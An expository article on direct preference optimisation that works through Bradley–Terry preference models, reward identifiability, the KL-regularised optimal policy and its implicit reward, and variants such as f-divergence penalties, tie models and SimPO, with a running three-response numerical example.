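# Using a Language Model's Own Likelihoods as Its Reward: How Direct Preference Optimisation Works and What Preference Data Can Identify

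## What do preference data record, and what does it mean to identify a reward from them?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where somebody has marked one response in each pair as better. Developers were already training a second network to score responses, then using reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO as a simpler way to do this. DPO drops the scoring network and computes the score from the probabilities that the language model and a frozen reference copy assign to the two responses, which turns the task into a classification problem. Some developers still include a DPO stage in post-training (the work that follows a model's initial training on text). *Olmo 3* (2025), *Jais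 2* (2026) and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describe one, while the recipe in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) goes from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning and distillation.

Long before language models existed, statisticians were studying how much a set of comparisons can establish about a score, and much of their answer also applies to language models.

### A language model as a policy

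A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a prompt x and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token; a sampler draws one and appends it, and the process repeats until a stop token comes up. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, which *DéjàQ* (2026) applies to language models in this way, each token is an action and the new state is the old text with that token added. A rule that assigns probabilities to actions is a policy, so the language model is a policy, written π. The probability of a whole response y with tokens y₁ to y_T is the product of the token probabilities, and its logarithm is therefore a sum:

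log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T−1)

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01 and log-probability −4.6 (all logarithms here are natural). For a response of several hundred tokens, the probability is inconveniently small, but the log-probability is an ordinary negative number. The model can compute the log-probability of any text in a single pass, including text it would almost never generate.

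The probabilities of all complete responses to a prompt add up to one, so some can rise only if others fall, whereas the scores in a table can all rise at once.

### What a comparison records

In the original DPO recipe, a fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt and a human labeller picks one. The dataset records this as a triple (x, y_w, y_l), where x is the prompt, y_w the winner and y_l the loser. The triple does not record how much better the winner was, whether both responses were poor, or whether another labeller would have agreed.

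With many triples, frequencies appear. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the distribution P that the triples come from and define the preference probability as

P(y ≻ y'|x) = P(x, y, y') / (P(x, y, y') + P(x, y', y)),

where P(x, y, y') is the probability of a triple in which y won and y' lost. In words: of all the times this pair comes up, how often does y win? The definition makes no mention of rewards, or of people.

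The chooser is often not a person. For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, Xu and colleagues kept only the prompts from an existing preference dataset. They had a pool of 24 models write new responses and a large Qwen model grade each one from one to five on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The response with the highest average became the winner and the one with the lowest became the loser, which gave 245,898 pairs. In 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the winner is a response by a 32-billion-parameter model and the loser is a response by a 0.6-billion-parameter model, with no judge comparing them. So the "labeller" can be a human, a judge model or a fixed rule. The mathematics is the same in each case, but the meaning of a reward fitted to the data depends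 on which kind of labeller produced it.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Getting from frequencies to a reward takes an assumption about how the labeller chooses. The usual one carries the names of Bradley and Terry, who proposed it in 1952, although Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, traces it back to Zermelo in 1929. It supposes that each response has a reward r(x, y) and that only the gap between two rewards matters:

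P(y ≻ y'|x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

The logistic function σ turns a gap of 0 into a probability of 50% and a gap of 3 into about 95%. Equivalently, the odds that y wins are e raised to the gap.

Suppose, for example, that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy π_ref, the frozen model from which training starts, gives them the probabilities below, and the labellers choose according to the rewards below.

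| Response | Reference probability | Reward | e^reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | 2 |
| C | 0.2 | log 4 ≈ 1.39 | 4 |

B beats A with probability 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3, C beats B with probability 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3, and C beats A with probability 4/(4 + 1) = 4/5. The reference policy gives the worst response, A, half the time and the best response, C, least often.

Under Bradley–Terry, any two of the three preference probabilities determine the third. The odds of C over B are 2 to 1 and the odds of B over A are 2 to 1, so the odds of C over A must be their product, 4 to 1, or 80%. If labellers kept to the first two rates but chose C over A only 60% of the time, no set of rewards would fit their choices. Bradley–Terry is therefore a claim about behaviour that can be false. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends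 reading it as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process".

The assumption holds by construction when the winners come from one generator, p₊, and the losers come independently from another, p₋. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the preference probabilities then fit Bradley–Terry exactly, with reward log(p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)). For the Olmo pairs, if no later filtering ties the two responses together, the reward is the log of how many times likelier the big model is to write a response than the small one. This reward may not measure quality. *Olmo 3* deliberately relies on it anyway, on the view that the contrast between the two responses matters more than how good either of them is.

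### Maximum likelihood and the two stages of RLHF

Nobody observes the rewards in the table. Maximum likelihood estimates them by asking which rewards would have made the recorded choices most probable. Say three labellers compare A and B, and B wins twice. If B wins with probability p, the probability of that record is proportional to p²(1 − p), which is largest at p = 2/3, and a win probability of 2/3 means a reward gap of log 2. For a whole dataset one multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded choices. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging gives a loss to minimise:

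L(r) = − average over triples of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

This is logistic regression, with the difference between two rewards as the input.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins here. In its first stage the developer minimises this loss over a neural network, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. That network is the explicit reward model. In the second stage the developer freezes it and adjusts the policy to maximise the KL-regularised objective, averaged over prompts:

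E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the policy equals the reference policy and grows as the policy moves weight onto responses that the reference rarely gives. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and that without a penalty the policy may produce text unlike that data or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The positive number β sets how strongly the divergence is penalised.

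In the example, where β is 1, always giving the best response, C, is worse than not training at all. A policy that stays at the reference has an expected reward of 0.49 and no penalty. A policy that always answers C has a reward of 1.39, but its penalty for departing from the reference is log(1/0.2) = 1.61, for a total of −0.22. At β = 0.1 the penalty falls to 0.16, and always answering C is better, with a total of 1.23 against 0.49.

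Because the policy's output is a string of discrete tokens, a developer cannot directly differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's parameters. The standard solution is a reinforcement-learning loop in which the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifts probability towards the responses that scored well. DPO avoids this computationally demanding loop by replacing the reward model's score with an implicit reward made from the policy's and the reference's log-probabilities. Some developers still use the loop. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses reinforcement learning against a reward model instead of DPO so that the training signal falls on responses the policy itself writes rather than on a fixed dataset.

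### Identifiability

Suppose the comparisons were unlimited and Bradley–Terry exactly right. Would the data then reveal the rewards? Compare the rewards of the example with the same rewards plus 10:

- Rewards 0, log 2, log 4: B beats A with probability σ(log 2 − 0) = 2/3.
- Rewards 10, 10 + log 2, 10 + log 4: B beats A with probability σ(10 + log 2 − 10) = 2/3.

Both sets of rewards also give the same probabilities for the other two pairs, so no number of comparisons could distinguish them. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data, together with the model's assumptions, determines it uniquely. Here, the gaps between rewards are identifiable, but their overall level is not. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) separates identifiability from the learning algorithm, because identifiability concerns what an infinite and exhaustive dataset would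 contain. A larger network or a better optimiser therefore can't make an unidentifiable quantity identifiable.

Doubling the rewards, however, would raise the probability that B beats A to σ(2 log 2) = 4/5, which would contradict the data. Under Bradley–Terry, disagreement among labellers therefore fixes the scale of the reward. A 2-to-1 split means a reward gap of log 2, and a 4-to-1 split means twice that. If labellers always picked the better response, the data would determine only the order of the three responses, not the reward gaps between them.

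The missing level matters for some uses of the reward but not others. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats such ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if every reward compatible with the data leads to the same result for that purpose. Adding 10 to every reward adds 10 to the expected reward of every policy and leaves the KL term unchanged, so the best policy stays the same. It also stays the same if the amount added differs from prompt to prompt. But the level does matter for a filter that discards any response with a score below 1. The filter would discard A and B under the original rewards and nothing under the shifted ones, though both sets of rewards fit the data equally well.

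Statisticians fix the level by convention, usually by setting one item's score to zero or making all the scores sum to zero. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) compare these choices in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* and recommend the zero sum because it minimises the total variance of the estimated scores. Both choices give the same predicted preference probabilities.

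### Existence, uniqueness and truth

In real training, the data are finite and labellers may not follow the model. Whether a best fit exists, whether it is unique, and whether it is correct then become separate questions, though they are easy to confuse.

A best-fitting reward may not exist, even for ordinary data. Suppose the data contain one comparison, in which C beat A. The likelihood is σ(r(C) − r(A)), which keeps rising as the gap between the rewards grows, so it has no maximum. Hunter, following a 1957 result by Ford, states more generally that the likelihood has no maximiser if one group of items wins every comparison against the rest.

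Now suppose labellers compare A and B many times, each wins at least once, and neither is ever compared with C. The fitted reward gap between A and B is finite, but C's reward can take any value because it doesn't appear in the loss. There are therefore infinitely many best fits, and they can differ by more than a constant added to every reward.

A best fit can exist and be unique but still be wrong. Suppose labellers prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, each with probability 2/3, and every pair comes up equally often. A best fit exists, and it is unique once a convention fixes the overall level of the rewards. By symmetry, it gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts a probability of 1/2 for every pair and is wrong about all of them. More labellers of the same kind would only estimate the wrong answer more precisely. Wu and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the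 true scores as the number of labellers grows, provided that the best fit exists and is unique. But their theorem assumes that choices follow Bradley–Terry, which guarantees that true scores exist.

These problems are worse for language-model data than for sports results. Teams in a league play each other repeatedly, whereas the online DPO stage of Apertus forms one pair per prompt in each batch, with one winner. If every prompt had its own rewards, a single pair would be like the case where C beat A once, with no best fit, and every response outside the pair would be like the C that nobody looked at. In practice, one network supplies the probabilities for all prompts, so training on a comparison for one prompt also changes the probabilities of responses to others. *ResponseRank* (2025) distinguishes this structured setting from the classical one, which has a fixed list of items, but argues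 that the classical results are still a guide, in that rewards are meaningful only up to a shift, and only between responses that similar training comparisons connect.

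## How can a model's own likelihoods replace the reward?

RLHF first estimates a reward from comparisons and then searches for the policy that does best on it. A short formula gives the exact result of that search, and it can be rearranged to give a reward for which a known policy is best. DPO uses the rearranged formula in its loss, so fitting the comparisons trains the policy directly.

### The best policy for a known reward

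Take one prompt, and suppose the developer knows the reward r. The KL-regularised objective is an average over the policy's own responses:

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))], with y drawn from π

Now multiply each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescale the products so that they add up to one:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sum Z(x) is the partition function. Taking logarithms gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). With this in place of r, the objective becomes

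β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy appears only in the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the only optimal policy. The formula predates DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues credit it to earlier reinforcement-learning research, some of it on controlling robots.

In the example with responses A, B and C, β is 1 and the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying them by e^reward (1, 2 and 4) gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Dividing these by their sum, Z = 1.9, gives π* = (0.263, 0.316, 0.421). The objective at π* is log 1.9 = 0.64, compared with 0.49 for the untrained reference and −0.22 for always answering C. At β = 0.1 the same calculation gives C a probability of 99.9%.

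The formula divides by β, so β must be positive. At β = 0 the penalty disappears, and any policy that chooses only the highest-reward responses is optimal. The reference must also give every response some probability. If π_ref(y|x) is zero, π*(y|x) is zero whatever the reward, and their ratio is undefined. Language models meet this condition in principle, since their output layer gives every token a positive probability. Finally, the maximisation is over all distributions, but a network of fixed size may be unable to represent π*, and training then cannot reach it.

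### From the policy back to the reward

The formula for π* is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 responses of 100 tokens alone, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z takes a lot of computation.

But Z(x) depends only on the prompt. In the rearranged formula, r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x), the last term is the same for every response to that prompt, so it drops out of the difference between two rewards:

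r(x, y) − r(x, y') = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π*(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x))

Each term on the right is an implicit reward. In the example, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are log(0.263/0.5) = −0.642, log(0.316/0.3) = 0.051 and log(0.421/0.2) = 0.744. Each is the original reward minus log 1.9. The gaps from A to B and from B to C are both 0.693, so the preference probabilities are the same as the original ones, 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5.

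Up to this point the derivation has assumed nothing about labellers. Bradley–Terry now enters, because it makes the preference probability a function of exactly this difference:

P(y ≻ y'|x) = σ(β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π*(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x)))

Nobody knows π*, so DPO puts a trainable policy π_θ in its place, where θ stands for the network's parameters, and fits it by maximum likelihood:

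L_DPO(θ) = − average over triples of log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

This is the same logistic regression that trains an explicit reward model, except that the reward is computed from the policy. Each triple requires four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the frozen reference, and training does not require sampling text from the policy. There is also no separate search for the best policy, because any policy that gives every response positive probability is already optimal for its own implicit reward (the reward in its equivalence class for which Z is 1).

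If Bradley–Terry holds and the network can represent π*, then π* minimises the population loss, because it predicts every preference probability correctly. Before training, π_θ equals π_ref, so every implicit reward is 0, every predicted preference is 50%, and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69 for every pair. The loss stays above zero even at π*. It averages 0.50 on comparisons of C with A, because labellers pick A a fifth of the time and no policy can predict when.

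The derivation also doesn't require the responses to come from a particular source, but Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated them as the reference. When that model was unavailable, as for a public dialogue dataset, they fine-tuned a model on the winning responses and used that model instead, to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the data.

### What one update does

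Let m be the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. The loss on one triple is −log σ(m), and its gradient is

∇L = −β σ(−m) [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

The first term in the bracket is the direction that supervised fine-tuning on the winner would take. The second is the same for the loser, with the sign reversed. The reference is frozen, so it contributes nothing to the bracket and affects the update only through the weight σ(−m). (The appendix of the DPO paper swaps winner and loser inside this weight; its main text has the correct version.)

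The weight is the probability that the current policy assigns to the opposite of the labeller's preference. It starts at 1/2 for every pair, approaches 1 when the policy ranks the rejected response far above the chosen one, and approaches 0 when it ranks the chosen response far above the rejected one. Without the weight, the update raises log π_θ(y_w|x) and lowers log π_θ(y_l|x) equally strongly for every pair, however far apart the two already are. Rafailov and colleagues report that this version can make the language model degenerate.

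The weight also determines where training converges. At π*, a comparison that C won has a weight of σ(−log 4) = 0.2, and one that A won has a weight of 0.8. C wins four of every five comparisons, so the total pull towards C is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, which equals the pull towards A from the fifth. The pulls cancel, and the gap stays at log 4.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give the resting point in terms of probabilities. If labellers prefer y to y' with probability p, then

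π*(y|x)/π*(y'|x) = (π_ref(y|x)/π_ref(y'|x)) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

For C and A, the reference ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the labellers' odds are 4, so the trained ratio at β = 1 is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. At β = 0.1, the odds are raised to the tenth power and the trained ratio is about 419,000. A small β therefore turns moderate agreement among labellers into near-certainty in the policy. If labellers are evenly split, the odds are 1 and the trained ratio equals the reference ratio for any β.

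### Rankings and ties

Some datasets contain rankings of several responses. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating one as a series of choices: the labeller picks the best response with probability proportional to e^reward, then the best of those remaining, and so on. For K responses in ranked order y₁ to y_K,

P(y₁ ≻ … ≻ y_K|x) = Π_k exp(r(x, y_k)) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(r(x, y_j))

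Substituting the rearranged formula puts a factor Z(x)^β in the numerator of every fraction and in each term of its denominator, so Z cancels again. What remains is

P(y₁ ≻ … ≻ y_K|x) = Π_k (π*(y_k|x)/π_ref(y_k|x))^β / Σ_{j≥k} (π*(y_j|x)/π_ref(y_j|x))^β

In the example, the rewards and the probability ratios both give the ranking C, B, A a probability of 4/7 × 2/3 = 0.38. With two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. The DPO loss for rankings is the negative logarithm of the ranking's probability, with π_θ in place of π*.

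Chen and colleagues use the same freedom to handle ties. They point out that the formula for the reward difference comes entirely from the KL-regularised objective, so it works in any choice model that depends on reward differences. In Davidson's 1970 model, if the tie parameter is set so that equally good responses tie half the time, C beats A with probability 4/9, loses with probability 1/9 and ties with probability 4/9. An earlier model by Rao and Kupper uses a threshold α instead, and a response wins with probability σ(m − α). With either model, a recorded tie moves the two implicit rewards towards each other, which doesn't happen in ordinary DPO.

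The choice of model matters in practice. For machine translation, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence and treated the two with the closest quality scores as a tied pair. When they labelled the slightly better translation in each tied pair as the winner and added these pairs to ordinary DPO, performance fell at nearly every distance from the reference. It did not fall with the two versions of DPO that model ties explicitly. The added pairs kept the policy closer to the reference both in ordinary DPO and in the versions with explicit ties, as the formula for evenly split labellers predicts.

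### Other penalties

The KL divergence is one way to measure how far a policy has moved. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, ask which other measures allow the same substitution. They consider f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(u(y)), with u(y) = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)

for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the KL divergence in DPO. To find the best policy one sets the derivative of the objective to zero for each response, with a multiplier λ to make the probabilities add up to one and a multiplier α(y) ≥ 0 to stop the probability of y from going negative. The result is

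r(x, y) = β f′(u(y)) + λ − α(y)

The multiplier λ is the same for every response, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's, as β log Z did. The multiplier α(y) varies between responses and does not cancel, but it is zero whenever the best policy gives y a positive probability. The substitution therefore works if the best policy gives every response a positive probability.

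Wang and colleagues prove that this holds if π_ref is positive everywhere, f′ is invertible, and zero lies outside the domain of f′. For the divergences in their list that meet the conditions on f′, f′(u) falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero, so the optimal policy gives even a terrible response a little probability. The loss then has the same form as in DPO, with f′ in place of the logarithm.

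The chi-squared divergence, with f(u) = ½(u − 1)², fails the test because its derivative at zero is only −1. In the example, at β = 0.25, the best policy under a chi-squared penalty assigns probability 0 to A, 0.27 to B and 0.73 to C. Reading the rewards back from these probabilities gives the correct gap between B and C, 0.69. But it gives a gap between A and B of 0.22 instead of 0.69, which implies that labellers prefer B to A 56% of the time instead of 67%. Lowering A's reward further would not change the policy, so A's reward can't be recovered from it.

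Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, fix this by adding the two penalties. The derivative of the sum is u + log u, so their method, χPO, replaces log u in the DPO loss with u + log u and clips very large margins. The KL penalty keeps every probability above zero at any positive weight.

The mixed penalty includes a chi-squared term because it restrains the policy more firmly than KL alone. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under KL can multiply a response's reference probability by up to about exp(R/β). Under the mixed penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/β. When R/β = 10, the limit is roughly 22,000 under KL and 11 under the mixed penalty.

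This leads to a guarantee about how much data is needed when the compared responses come from the reference. Huang and colleagues measure how well such data cover a policy by the average of π/π_ref over that policy's responses. In the example, this average is 2 for always answering A and 5 for always answering C. The number of comparisons χPO needs to do nearly as well as a target policy grows with the average for that target alone, while the number DPO needs grows with the largest average among all the policies the network can represent. The guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry, a realisable optimum and bounded implicit rewards. It also requires a suitable β, and the best value depends on quantities the developer doesn't know.

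The scores below leave out the factor β and any constants. The last two columns come from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on dialogue preferences. Higher entropy means more varied responses.

| Penalty | Score replacing the reward | Does the normalising term cancel? | Alignment accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π_ref), as in DPO | log u | Yes | 67.2% | 12.25 |
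| Jensen–Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | Yes | 66.8% | 12.31 |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π) | −1/u | Yes | 54.3% | 13.01 |
| Chi-squared | u | Only if no probability reaches zero | – | – |
| Chi-squared plus KL | u + log u | Yes | – | – |

The KL penalty in DPO gave the highest accuracy and the least variety. Reversing its arguments increased variety somewhat but lowered accuracy by 13 points, which is a poor trade-off for most purposes. The Jensen–Shannon penalty gave nearly the same results as DPO's KL penalty on both measures.

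Some methods are named for an f-divergence that they use for something other than the penalty. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses f-divergences to measure the separation between good and bad responses, and keeps DPO's log-ratio as the implicit reward.

### What leaving KL costs

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DPO Unchained* that KL is special among the many penalties that work. Training often proceeds in rounds, with the policy from one round serving as the reference for the next. They therefore require that a given policy incur the lowest loss when the reference is that policy itself. Statisticians call such a loss proper. A forecaster who states probabilities for several outcomes minimises the expected value of a proper loss by stating the true ones.

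The penalties that meet the requirement are Bregman divergences, a family that includes KL. The normalising multiplier still cancels for all of them, but the score of a response y may depend on the probabilities of all the other responses, which nobody can compute for a language model. A separable loss avoids this because its score for y depends only on the probability of y.

Zhou and colleagues prove that, with more than two possible responses, the only loss that is both proper and separable is the logarithmic one, which leads to KL. Versions of this theorem go back almost seventy years. Squared loss, for example, is not proper with three outcomes. Suppose their true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a forecaster who gave probability q to the actual outcome loses (1 − q)². The forecast with the lowest expected loss is 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03, so a forecaster does better by misreporting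 the probabilities. With only two outcomes, squared loss is proper.

Any penalty other than KL therefore lacks either properness or separability. The other penalties that Wang and colleagues use are separable, since the score depends on one response at a time, but they are not proper. The derivation Wang and colleagues give is still valid because it never uses properness, and each of their penalties is still zero only when the policy equals the reference. The theorem is an objection to these penalties only if one accepts the requirement about rounds of training.

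Zhou and colleagues also show how to keep the convenience without strict separability. In their loss, every response contributes a term, but all but two terms cancel in the difference between two scores. Applied to the logarithmic loss, this construction replaces log π with the log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)). They identify this design in ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which works without a reference. For a response of several hundred tokens, though, π is so small that the odds and the probability are almost equal. The change therefore matters only if the method first converts π into something larger, such as an average per token.

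Their main theorem concerns the link DPO assumes between rewards and choices. Any loss that strictly increases with the loser's score minus the winner's, even a non-convex one, is compatible with any model of choice in a broad family. This family includes Bradley–Terry and models in which labellers may decline to choose. A developer can therefore use a new loss of this kind without inventing a new theory of human choice to justify it. The theorem excludes losses that rise again when the winner's score exceeds the loser's by a large margin, such as the squared loss in IPO, another variant of DPO.

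### Scores without a reference

A more drastic change is to drop the reference. *SimPO* (2024) replaces the implicit reward with the policy's average log-probability per token, and requires the winner to lead by a margin γ. Writing |y| for the number of tokens in y, the loss on a triple is

−log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ)

The aim is to train on the same quantity that governs generation, because DPO's implicit reward can rank responses differently from the policy's own probabilities. With β = 2 in the example, the best policy is (0.378, 0.320, 0.302), so A remains the most common response although its implicit reward is the lowest. *SimPO* reports better results than earlier methods across several training set-ups. Its score also saves memory because it needs no reference model, but DPO can save as much if the developer runs the reference model before training.

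Part of the score can be derived in a similar way to DPO's. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so that the policy maximises E[r(x, y)] + αH(π), where H(π) = −Σ_y π(y|x) log π(y|x) and α is a positive weight. The best policy is proportional to exp(r/α), and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = α log π(y|x) + α log Z(x). Z(x) again cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, leaving a difference of plain log-probabilities.

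For a finite set of responses, this is DPO with a reference that gives every response the same probability. In the example, with α = 1, the best policy is (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), or (0.143, 0.286, 0.571), whereas DPO with the original reference gave (0.263, 0.316, 0.421). Both policies fit the preference data perfectly. They differ because only the second keeps the original reference's tendency to answer A.

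The difference is clearest when labellers are evenly split between A and B. DPO would then keep the reference's ratio of 5 to 3, but the plain log-probability score would push the two towards equal probability. In real text, one of two equally good responses may have ordinary wording and the other strange wording, and the reference records that difference. A uniform distribution over strings of tokens can't replace the reference, because almost all such strings are gibberish, and no such distribution exists if responses have no maximum length.

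SimPO's other two ingredients do not come from the entropy objective. Çağatan and Akgün call them empirical modifications, added afterwards. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens can reverse a ranking. For example, a response of ten tokens with probability 0.5 each has a total log-probability of −6.9, and a response of twenty tokens with probability 0.6 each has a total of −10.2, but the longer response has the higher average. Simply weighting each response's share of the entropy bonus by β/|y| does not produce SimPO's score either, because the condition for the best policy then contains an additional β/|y|, which cancels only if the two responses are equally long.

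Zhou and colleagues justify both SimPO's use of the average log-probability and its margin. The average log-probability corresponds to the single number that best approximates all the token probabilities, as measured by KL. But using a different divergence in the same argument gives a length correction that adds a term instead of dividing, so the argument is consistent with SimPO's choice but gives no reason to prefer it. They interpret the margin as room for labellers who decline to choose. σ(m − γ) does have the same form as the Rao–Kupper win probability, with γ as the threshold, but SimPO's training data contain no ties from which to estimate γ.

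Çağatan and Akgün tested the entropy objective, which uses no reference model, in RLHF's reinforcement-learning loop. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, replacing the KL penalty with a length-normalised entropy bonus. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, training with the KL penalty remained stable, but with the entropy bonus all three models over-optimised, meaning the reward model's scores stopped reflecting real quality.

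Lower learning rates helped the smallest and largest models. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still ended up worse than before reinforcement learning, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸. When the smallest model improved, it improved about as much without the entropy bonus, so the bonus does not explain why training was stable. Each configuration was run only once, so the odd result for the middle size is hard to interpret.

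These experiments test the objective behind SimPO's score, not SimPO itself, which trains on a fixed dataset. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed dataset and the margin partly substitute for a reference model. If so, SimPO's stability depends on the data and the settings, and the derivation does not guarantee it.

*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which DPO's log-ratio is the only score that leads to the target policy. The condition is that winners come from the reference policy and losers from another policy π_l, chosen so that π_ref/π_l is proportional to (π*/π_ref)^β. Pukdee and colleagues' result for pairs from two generators then gives a Bradley–Terry reward of log(π_ref/π_l), which equals β log(π*/π_ref) plus a constant. The reference policy appears in the score because the condition already contains it. If the labellers' rewards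 were β log π* instead, the plain log-probability would be the right score.

Only experiments can show which description fits real data better. On synthetic data that satisfied their condition, Won and colleagues found that DPO converged to the target policy and came closer to it than SimPO, ORPO and two other methods. They then trained Mistral 7B on two instruction-following datasets, once with β log(π/π_ref) as the score and once with β log π, at four values of β. A separate reward model rated the log-ratio version's responses higher. Unlike SimPO, the β log π version used neither length normalisation nor a margin, so the result is evidence against plain log-probabilities but only weak evidence about SimPO.

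## Which reward does a given policy stand for?

In the example with responses A, B and C, the trained policy's implicit rewards are all 0.64 lower than the labellers' rewards, so the gaps between them are the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove that shifting every reward by the same amount does not change the policy. Their proof assumes that β and the reference policy are known. Without that information, the same policy is compatible with any reward.

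### Equivalent rewards

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards r and r′ equivalent if r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x) for some function f of the prompt alone. A reward and all its equivalents form an equivalence class. They give two lemmas about what the rewards in a class have in common.

**Lemma 1.** Equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities. The shift f(x) cancels from every reward gap, as the added 10 did earlier, and from every fraction in the Plackett–Luce formula for rankings.

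**Lemma 2.** Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies every product π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) and their sum, Z(x), by exp(f(x)/β). The optimal policy divides each product by Z(x), so this factor cancels.

Both lemmas also hold in reverse. If two rewards give the same preference probability for every pair, their gaps are equal because σ is one-to-one, and rewards with equal gaps differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. If two rewards have the same optimal policy for the same β and reference, then β log(π*/π_ref) is the same for both, and the rewards can differ only in the term β log Z(x). Unlimited comparisons of every pair therefore identify the reward's class but not the exact reward, and the class is enough to determine the optimal policy.

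The reward's level can still matter during training. Rafailov and colleagues point out that leaving out the term β log Z(x) can make the gradient estimates very noisy in RLHF's reinforcement learning. Developers compensate by training another network to estimate a baseline, or by subtracting the reward of a human-written response. DPO's implicit reward needs no such baseline.

### The member that DPO selects

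Theorem 1 of the DPO paper states that if β is positive and the reference gives every response a positive probability, every equivalence class contains a reward of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for some policy π. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward r in the class produces such a reward. The new reward is still in the class because β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and the new reward equals β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) by the rearranged formula for the optimal policy π*.

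Each class contains only one such reward. Suppose two policies, π and π′, both gave such a reward in the same class. The two rewards would differ by some f(x), so π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β). Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), so f(x) is zero and the policies are identical.

An equation picks out this member without mentioning a policy:

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) = 1

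For the implicit reward, each term of the sum is π(y|x). In the example, raising every reward by 10 changes the sum from 1.9 to 1.9e¹⁰, and subtracting the logarithm of the sum gives the same three implicit rewards. The equation only fixes the level of the rewards, as does the statisticians' convention that scores sum to zero, but it also makes it possible to compute the optimal policy from the reward without another sum over responses.

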